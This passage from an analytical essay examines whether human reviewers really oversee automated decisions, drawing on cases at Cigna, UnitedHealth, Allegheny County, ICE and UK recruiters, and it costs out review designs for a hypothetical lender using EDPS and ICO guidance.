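This evidence covers how the task was designed, but it can't show how many caseworkers took the easier option without an override rate and some measure of how often IPIC is wrong. The Polish system had the same imbalance, however, and researchers found that it discouraged staff from overriding it.

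### Recruiters and the candidates at the bottom

In March 2026 the ICO published findings from more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

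Hiring managers with many applications to review were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated.

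Hiring managers don't fit neatly into either front-line or senior staff. They review individual candidates, as recruiters do, but many also manage a team and will manage whoever they hire. Few people in the organisation have a better claim to decide. Yet a manager with the same authority over every candidate reviewed some properly and others not at all, depending on the colour beside the candidate's name.

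An overall override rate would hide this. If a tool rates 40 of 400 candidates green and 250 red, a manager who reads the greens carefully and turns down 20 of them has overridden the tool in 5% of all cases and half of the green ones. Those rates suggest vigorous review even if the manager rejected all 250 reds unread, and so never overrode the tool for the people it harmed. An employer that wants to know whether its review protects candidates has to calculate the override rate for reds separately.

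The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. This can be lawful if the employer provides the safeguards for solely automated decisions. A rejected candidate with a real right to a review may be better off than one whose application a person only glanced at.

### Doctors at Cigna

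A reviewer's professional standing does not guarantee a real review. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than each of the lender's clerks spends reviewing in a month. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, who described fifty claims taking about ten seconds.

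These reviewers had the formal authority and, as doctors, presumably the competence, but they had no information about the patients because they didn't open the files. A licensed doctor who approves a batch of 50 denials this way knows no more about each patient than someone without medical training would.

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* calls the story "riddled with factual errors" and describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. According to The Hospitalist, the company also says the technology checks the coding on standard, low-cost procedures.

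Comparing a procedure code with a list of accepted diagnoses doesn't take long, and a fast denial may well be correct. But if the comparison is that mechanical, the doctor's signature adds nothing to it, although the legal requirement for a doctor is based on the assumption that it does.

Cigna may also have judged its doctors partly on speed. In a later investigation, which the doctors' group PNHP republished, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined spreadsheets from early 2022. These counted the cases each medical director handled and listed a "handle time" for each type of task. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Debbie Day, a former medical director, said it was the most they were supposed to take. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, she also said that speed helped to determine raises and bonuses. Cigna said it didn't use the scores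 to track individual doctors.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in a federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and denied that the algorithm rejected claims without review.

### A target of 1% at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide".

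For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician who kept someone in for one extra day would miss it by a wide margin. If it applied to a clinician's average, they could give one patient five more days, but only by shortening other patients' stays by about five days in total. In both cases, the clinician could still have full formal authority over every stay.

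Under such a goal, staff would have a reason to match the projection whether or not it was right. A low override rate would therefore be almost no evidence about the tool, and it wouldn't show what the clinicians believed.

The families of two deceased patients brought the case in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode the judgement of the patients' doctors and cut off necessary care. A judge let part of the case go ahead, and the court later refused UnitedHealth's request to narrow the evidence it had to disclose, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

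On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) calls the case a "putative class action", meaning the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients.

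At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The evidence for the 1% goal is therefore still a press report about internal documents, and the company's description of the tool as a guide is still untested. The documents themselves could show which account is closer to the truth, particularly if they record what happened to staff who missed the goal.

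### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For the highest scores, the tool displays a "High Risk Protocol" label to the call screeners who take the reports, which makes an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor overrides it, according to the civil liberties group ACLU. For most other reports, the screener sees the numeric score or a low-risk label.

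At one point a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could work out what the scores should have been, so they used the fault as a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

Reviewers disagreed with the software more often when it had made a mistake, which would not have happened if they had rejected scores at random. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that reviewers caught errors, because an override rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a contrary one.

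The study also suggests that a compulsory signature doesn't always prevent disagreement. Screeners had to persuade someone else before they could depart from a mandatory investigation, but the errors still made a difference. There may have been more overrides without the rule, though the study doesn't show how many it discouraged.

Researchers who analysed the county's early data found that screeners disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press report republished by Medical Xpress (2022). They also found that the tool alone would have flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. County officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers could always override the tool.

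Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions and interviewed workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. They said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for things they knew the tool handled badly. They could do this because they had heard the allegation itself, whereas the tool used the county's records.

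Although the gap was smaller, Cheng and colleagues report more mixed results on accuracy. But the workers were evidently making their own decisions.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a rare direct comparison by seniority, found that senior call screeners in Allegheny consistently sent more reports for investigation than junior and temporary screeners did when the reports had the same characteristics and scores.

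Senior screeners therefore made different decisions, though not necessarily better or more independent ones. Someone who is generally keener to investigate will override more low scores and fewer high ones, so the senior screeners would look more willing to challenge the software on low scores and more deferential on high ones. They may have learned from cases that went wrong, or may simply have become more cautious. The finding is also weak evidence about managers, because the senior staff were still screeners.

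### Officers and supervisors in US immigration detention

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain or release the people it arrests. An officer can accept or depart from the recommendation, and a supervisor then makes the final decision. Senior staff take part in individual cases more regularly under this system than under any other described here.

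In the first year, officers overrode nearly 22% of the decisions made by ICE's risk assessment tool. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the rate fell to 7.6%, according to a government review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Officers still had the same power to override the tool. If ICE adjusted it to recommend what officers already wanted, they would have had less to override, whether or not their preferences were sound.

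Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined written dissents between 2012 and 2016 and found that officers were more likely to object when the tool classed someone as low risk than when it classed them as high risk. Officers who sought an override were often trying to be harsher than the software, so a higher override rate could have made release less likely.

ICE then removed release on bond from the tool's recommendations in 2015, according to The Intercept (2020), and in 2017 it removed release altogether. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes an ICE spokesman noting that staff could still override the tool.

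*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compared decisions made shortly before and after a suggestion was suddenly removed from the screen in 2017. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, so about 50 more people in every 1,000 cases stayed in detention. Officers and supervisors seem to have been relying on the suggestion, since removing it should have made little difference if they had been making up their own minds.

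ICE also changed the tool so that it referred cases to supervisors without a recommendation two-thirds less often, though supervisors kept the final say. The tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations.

A low override rate is more informative here than it was in Poland, because the same agency had handled similar cases just before the change. Those cases show roughly what its staff did when the tool still offered release. As in Poland, the error rate is unknown, and people can reasonably disagree about whom to detain. Both the change in the recommendation and the drop in referrals may have contributed, so the study can't show how much of the effect was due to deference alone. Some staff may also have followed the new settings because they read them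 as an instruction from the agency's leadership.

### Whether rank predicted real review

| System | Reviewers | Power on paper | Time per case | Override rate | Pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Advisers | Change any profile | 5.2 minutes for the interview | 0.58%, or below 4% | Logged changes, written reasons, fear of superiors |
| UK Home Office | Caseworkers | Reject any recommendation | – | – | Reasons required only for rejecting |
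| UK recruitment | Hiring managers | Choose any candidate | A glance at low scorers | – | Volume of applications |
| Cigna | Doctors | Approve or deny a claim | 1.2 seconds, as reported | – | Measured speed, though Cigna disputes its use |
| UnitedHealth | Clinical staff | Treat the projection as a guide | – | – | Reported goal of staying within 1% |
| Allegheny County | Call screeners, with supervisors for the highest scores | Depart from the score | – | About a third | Supervisor's approval for some overrides |
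| US immigration detention | Officers, then supervisors | Depart from the recommendation | – | 22%, later 7.6% | Tool no longer offered release |

In these cases, reviewers' rank did not predict whether they really reviewed the software's output. The clearest evidence of people catching the software's mistakes comes from call screeners, who needed permission for some overrides. The weakest review on record came from doctors. Polish advisers and American detention supervisors had different ranks, but both groups mostly went along with the software.

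Seven systems are too few to rule out an effect of rank, and they aren't a fair sample. Several became known through a leaked document or a complaint, so senior reviewers who quietly did the job well would be missing. Comparisons within a single system are safer, and in most of them behaviour varied while rank stayed the same. Polish advisers with identical powers behaved differently from one office to the next. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study reviewed green candidates but not red ones. ICE's supervisors had the same rank before and after 2017, but releases halved. Only the Allegheny comparison found a difference by seniority, in how readily people investigated.

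Experience doesn't seem to protect reviewers much from an AI's mistakes. The EDPS describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI help, and wrong suggestions made them less accurate whatever their level of experience. It also reports that judges in the Basque Country, who have more formal authority than most reviewers, often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool they used to predict severe domestic violence.

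The cases also differed in other ways, including whether reviewers had information the software lacked. Allegheny's screeners had heard the allegation, while Cigna's doctors reportedly hadn't opened the file. This can't be the whole explanation, because Polish advisers met every person they profiled.

The difficulty of disagreeing with the tool probably mattered more in Poland than in Allegheny. A Polish adviser with about five minutes had to write a justification, knowing that the ministry could see it and that a manager might object. Allegheny screeners also had to go to a supervisor about the highest scores, but the county publicly defended its tool by saying that workers were free to override it. Some Polish managers banned overrides, so they seem unlikely to have defended their tool that way.

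The organisations' own interests also differed. An insurer saves money when its staff uphold a denial or a short stay, and ICE had changed its tool to detain more people. In those systems, a reviewer who overrode the software was also going against the employer, and more senior staff usually have more reason to care about the employer's goals. Allegheny County had no obvious interest in its screeners agreeing with the score, but the lender has an interest in its reviewers doing so, at least when its software refuses a borrower who might default.

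## Ways of giving reviewers authority at scale

The fullest published list of ways to give reviewers real authority is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the regulator issued in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions. The checklist doesn't include costs, although some items are far more expensive than others.

### Power in the job description

The EDPS wants a reviewer's task description to state explicitly that the reviewer can override the system. The lender would add to every clerk's job description that the clerk may reverse a refusal without approval. This takes almost no effort and gives clerks formal authority over every refusal they read.

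Written authority is of little use to reviewers who have as little time as the Polish advisers had. The EDPS is most concrete about workload, where it wants a maximum quota for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or upsetting decisions. At 10 minutes a case and six hours of reviewing a day, each of the lender's clerks would have a quota of 36 refusals. Fourteen clerks working 20 days a month could review 10,080, just enough for the lender's 10,000. If one clerk is ill for a week, 100 refusals are left over, and the lender must delay them, hire a fifteenth clerk or, most cheaply, raise the quota.

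The EDPS also wants organisations to record and analyse every override. A log of overrides alone would repeat the Polish problem, because it would record only disagreement. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, comes closer to avoiding this because it also expects a log of review decisions and what the reviewer considered. It recommends a way to reopen decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". A clerk can still reverse decisions alone if the reversals are checked afterwards, but not if each one needs a countersignature.

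The EDPS expressly links protection from reprisal to the power to halt the whole system, but not to the power to override a single decision. It also wants failures to lead to a search for root causes instead of scapegoats, but a clerk who gets a poor appraisal for reversing 40 refusals a month hasn't been involved in any obvious failure. The lender would therefore need its own rule, for example that a clerk's bonus doesn't depend on how many refusals they reverse or on later defaults.

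An organisation's plans can also leave out the power to change a decision. The Belastingdienst's *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), the Dutch tax administration's plan for testing 102 risk-selection tools, defines meaningful human intervention by whether the official can judge if a selection was right. Its glossary attributes this definition to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. But the AP replied in its detailed assessment of the plan, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, that staff must also be able to change the automated decision when they check a case by hand.

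### Limits by amount

Most lenders would limit which clerks can reverse a refusal on a large loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

Suppose the lender's clerks can approve loans up to $5,000, and 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals are for larger amounts. The quickest option is for clerks to read everything and send the team leader only the larger refusals they want to reverse. If there are 30 of these and each takes 20 minutes, the team leader needs 10 hours. But nobody with the authority to change the other 970 has read them, so they look solely automated under the ICO's draft test.

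Sending all 1,000 straight to someone with a higher limit would take 167 hours, about four times as long as the team leader has. The lender could instead give two experienced clerks extra training and then the higher limit. They would have more authority over refusals than their colleagues without managing anyone.

The size of a loan is a poor guide to how much a refusal hurts. Someone who needs $800 to repair the car they drive to work may suffer more than someone who wanted $20,000 for a kitchen. A rule for vulnerable applicants would help, but the lender often won't know which applicants those are.

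### Two reviewers

The EDPS wants more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. Under the GDPR, the automatic refusal of credit also counts as serious, so a cautious lender might apply the rule to every refusal. That would take 3,333 hours a month and 28 clerks.

It might not even help applicants. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, and each reviewer spots 60% of the wrong ones but also mistakenly reverses 5% of the correct ones. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when they disagree:

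| Rule | Wrong refusals reversed, of 200 | Correct refusals reversed, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 120 | 490 |
| Either of two can reverse | 168 | 956 |
| Both must agree to reverse | 72 | 25 |

If two reviewers must agree to reverse a refusal, more wrong refusals will stand than if one reviewer could decide alone. A second reviewer instead protects people when both must agree to a harmful decision, as Uber said its staff had to before closing an account. In practice, a second reviewer would probably make less difference, because both people see the same score and may make the same mistakes.

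The EDPS would resolve disagreements between reviewers with a documented tie-breaker, escalating to senior management where necessary. On these assumptions, the two reviewers would disagree on 1,027 refusals a month, far too many for the head of credit to settle. At the same rate, they would disagree on ten out of 100 fraud accusations, which the head of credit could settle in an afternoon. Using two reviewers is therefore better suited to serious decisions that are rarely made.

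One part of this procedure could weaken front-line reviewers. The EDPS extends escalation to cases where a reviewer disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its output. A clerk can therefore uphold a high-confidence refusal alone but may need someone else to decide whether to overturn it, even when the system is wrong.

### A separate desk for challenges

The EDPS wants accessible appeals but doesn't specify who should hear them. Dutch public bodies must not let the original decision-maker or that person's subordinates handle objections. A lender could do much the same by setting up a small review team outside the credit department.

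To handle 300 challenges a month, the desk needs two people, one of them part-time. They should be able to reverse refusals for loans of any size. If they had to ask the head of credit to approve larger loans, those challenges would go back to the department that refused the applications.

The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and job descriptions to set out their reporting lines. If the lender pays an outside firm to run the review desk, the ICO expects the lender to check that the firm carries out reviews as directed. The firm has no stake in the lender's software, but wanting its contract renewed may make it less independent.

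If the desk reverses 60 of the 300 refusals it reviews, the clerks or the software are missing something. But it reviews only refusals that people complain about, so it can't estimate how many others were wrong.

### Teams that combine knowledge

The best evidence for reviewing in a team comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at an American child protection agency (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. In a random selection of cases, they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore.

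Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The gains came mainly in complicated cases. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them to discuss things it didn't capture, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

In such a team, the people who know the case decide together with someone senior, so nobody has to send a recommendation upwards and wait. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams. This suggests that the supervisors may have helped, but the trial can't show whether they did, because it randomised access to the score, not the make-up of the teams.

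If five people each spend 10 minutes on a refusal, the review takes 50 minutes of staff time. Reviewing 10,000 refusals a month this way would take 8,333 hours, or 70 reviewers. The lender could manage five-person reviews for the 100 hardest cases, which would take 83 hours a month.

The Belastingdienst uses mixed teams to test tools rather than to decide cases. Each team has seven members: a lead writer, a privacy lawyer, a data scientist, a tax specialist, a technical specialist, a privacy adviser, and the tool's product owner or another manager with a mandate over it. This last member can act on what the others find. One of the risks listed in the plan is that a tool has no owner.

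This takes a lot of staff time. The Belastingdienst planned for 264 working days per tool in the first phase, 209 of them from the departments using the tools. It expected to need about 12,550 days in 2026 and 9,200 in 2027, or 213 per tool on average, and aimed to test 40 tools by the end of 2026. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) praised the mix of expertise and the support from senior leadership. In its covering letter, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), it called the plan a solid basis but warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

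The plan explicitly excludes correcting past decisions made with tools that turn out to break the rules. A taxpayer singled out by a discriminatory rule last year would still need an official with power over their case.

### Stopping the software

A clerk who corrects one wrong refusal doesn't fix what caused it. Suppose the lender's software misreads the pay of agency workers and wrongly refuses 56 of them a month. Each of the 14 clerks sees about four of these cases among more than 700 refusals, and may correct all four without suspecting a pattern. Someone who reads all the override logs together is much more likely to notice it.

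The EDPS therefore wants reviewers to have "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory assembly lines. They could pause or halt the entire system if they suspected a systemic problem, which is a much bigger power than reversing one refusal. If the lender's system were halted, clerks would have to decide applications without a score, including the roughly 500 it now refuses each working day. If each of those took 30 minutes, 14 clerks could decide 168 a day. The backlog would grow by 332 a day, before counting applications the software would have approved.

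A narrower pause would hold back refusals and let approvals continue. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback in advance and deciding how long it should last while developers fix the system.

There are good reasons to separate the power to stop the software from the power to restart it. Clerks are well placed to notice that something is wrong but usually can't tell whether a repair has worked. The head of credit can order tests, but may have a sales or loss target that makes an early restart attractive. The lender could let any clerk pause refusals for a day and require someone outside the credit department to approve the restart.

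The most likely failure is that nobody ever presses the button. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies, where this is safe, and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. These tests would at least show the lender whether its clerks notice a systemic fault and dare to report it.

### The lender's arrangement

The lender can combine these powers into two workable designs. The hours are based on assumed times of 10 minutes for an ordinary review and 30 minutes for a challenge, and on the 10% audit sample that the EDPS gives as an example.

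| Task | Who has the power | Monthly hours if clerks review every refusal | Monthly hours if review is only on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a refusal up to $5,000 | Any clerk, alone | 1,500 | 0 |
| Reverse a larger refusal | Experienced clerks with a higher limit | 167 | 0 |
| Hear a challenge | A separate desk, for any amount | 150 | 150 |
| Check a 10% sample | An auditor outside the credit department | 167 | 167 |
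| Pause refusals | Any clerk, challenge reviewer or auditor | As needed | As needed |
| Answer for the software | Head of credit, who needs outside agreement to restart it | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,994 | 327 |

Not counting the head of credit, the lender needs 17 people for the first design and three for the second. The team leader does not have to take part in either, and could spend the time on training and on cases that clerks choose to discuss.

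### Reviewing only when someone asks

Because the difference is 14 salaries, many lenders will treat their refusals as solely automated and offer review on request. The GDPR allows this under its exceptions for contracts and consent, and UK law now allows it more freely.

Public bodies have less choice. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Belastingdienst that the contract and consent exceptions usually don't apply to it, and that human intervention after a decision doesn't by itself make profiling lawful.

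The main objection is that few people request a review. If 3% of the 200 wrongly refused applicants ask for one, the lender hears from six of them. Wrongly refused applicants may be more likely to ask than people with hopeless applications, but even if 15% of them do, that is only 30, and the other 170 remain wrongly refused.

At the 60% detection rate, reviewing everything beforehand would correct 120 of the 200 wrongful refusals and take about 14 hours of staff time per correction. Review on request might correct the refusals of all 30 people who ask, at five hours each. It uses staff time more efficiently but leaves far more people wrongly refused, so the choice depends on whether the lender would rather save staff time or reduce mistakes.

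The request rate also depends on what applicants know. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that people who don't know a decision was automated can't use their rights, and that those who do ask for a review can't influence the quality of the reviewer. She wants organisations to include reviewers' qualifications and performance in their policies and impact assessments. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is both whether the affected person can understand, question and reshape the decision and whether the professional exercises sound judgement.

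For review on request to be a real option, the lender would need to put the main reason for the refusal and a link to the challenge desk in the same message. The lender could also send refusals close to the cut-off to a clerk without waiting for a request, which would give the applicants least likely to complain some chance of a correction. At 10 minutes each, 500 of these reviews would take about 83 hours.

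### Whether review gives false comfort

The policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Requiring a reviewer then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and, when something goes wrong, by shifting the blame from the agency's leaders and the vendor to the front-line operator.

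On this view, most of the EDPS's boxes are irrelevant, because a clerk with a better job description still can't fix a bad system. Green has also pointed to tight schedules and large numbers of cases, and he doubts that people are good at evaluating such decisions, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically. A private lender has no electorate, so its board or a regulator would have to do this instead. The Dutch plan is fairly close to the first stage, but it comes years late, because the Belastingdienst is testing tools already in use, the oldest of which dates from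 the mid-1990s.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing when the human has no evident effect. They cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better when the human was better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

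Grimon and Mills provide the strongest evidence against the general pessimism. They estimate that social workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every high score wouldn't have improved results. But they studied a score added to a working human process, while the lender would be adding clerks to a working automated one. The social workers also had information the algorithm lacked, an advantage that a clerk who sees only the credit file would not have. Grimon and Mills also had to estimate the algorithm's performance alone, because a trial without human decision-makers was legally and practically impossible.

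*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a more ambiguous result from a field experiment in selective college admissions. Showing reviewers one model's score instead of another's did not systematically change their decisions. This eases the fear that an arbitrary choice of model decides who gets in. But the same result could occur if reviewers ignored the scores, and the paper warns against treating it as proof of real oversight.

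*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, also argues that meaningful oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free. According to the study, oversight is workable for narrow tools, where a person only has to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context. A credit score is such a tool, so the lender can oversee it more easily than a police force can oversee software that writes the analysis itself.

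Green seems right that having a reviewer doesn't justify adopting doubtful software. The EDPS accepts much of this, denying that oversight is a "silver bullet" and saying that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly shouldn't go live. But Green doesn't show that applicants are better off without anyone who can reverse a mistake. Even well-tested software will wrongly refuse some people, and the lender won't know which ones when it approves the software.

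### Answering for the system

The head of credit chooses the software, the cut-off score, the number of clerks and how their bonuses work. If clerks miss errors because they have 40 seconds a case, nobody below the head of credit can give them more time. Making each clerk answer for each refusal puts the responsibility on the people with the least control over how often refusals are wrong.

Senior staff can answer for the system without reading more files. The ICO wants organisations to report test results to senior management. The EDPS wants management to see measures such as error detection and override frequency, and top managers to be trained in oversight too. With 10 hours a month, the head of credit could read 60 refusals, or study how many planted errors the clerks caught, how many challenges succeeded, and whether some groups of applicants fared worse than others.

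Bad results need to lead to action. The lender could decide in advance that if clerks catch fewer than 30 of 50 planted errors, the head of credit must reduce the clerks' caseload or pause refusals. It would also have to decide how many justified reversals count as "frequent intervention", a term the EDPS doesn't define. Without a threshold, a head of credit can be nominally answerable for bad results every month without having to act on them.

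Monthly figures can lead to better software, but like sampling, they come too late for an applicant who needed a loan on the third of the month. That applicant still needs a clerk or a challenge desk with the power to reverse the refusal.

Senior staff given this responsibility can also end up signing reports without reading them. The AP told the Belastingdienst to regularly check the substance of its teams' tests, not just whether the teams had carried them out. At the lender, the auditor would do this, and should report to the board rather than to the head of credit, whose figures the auditor would be checking.
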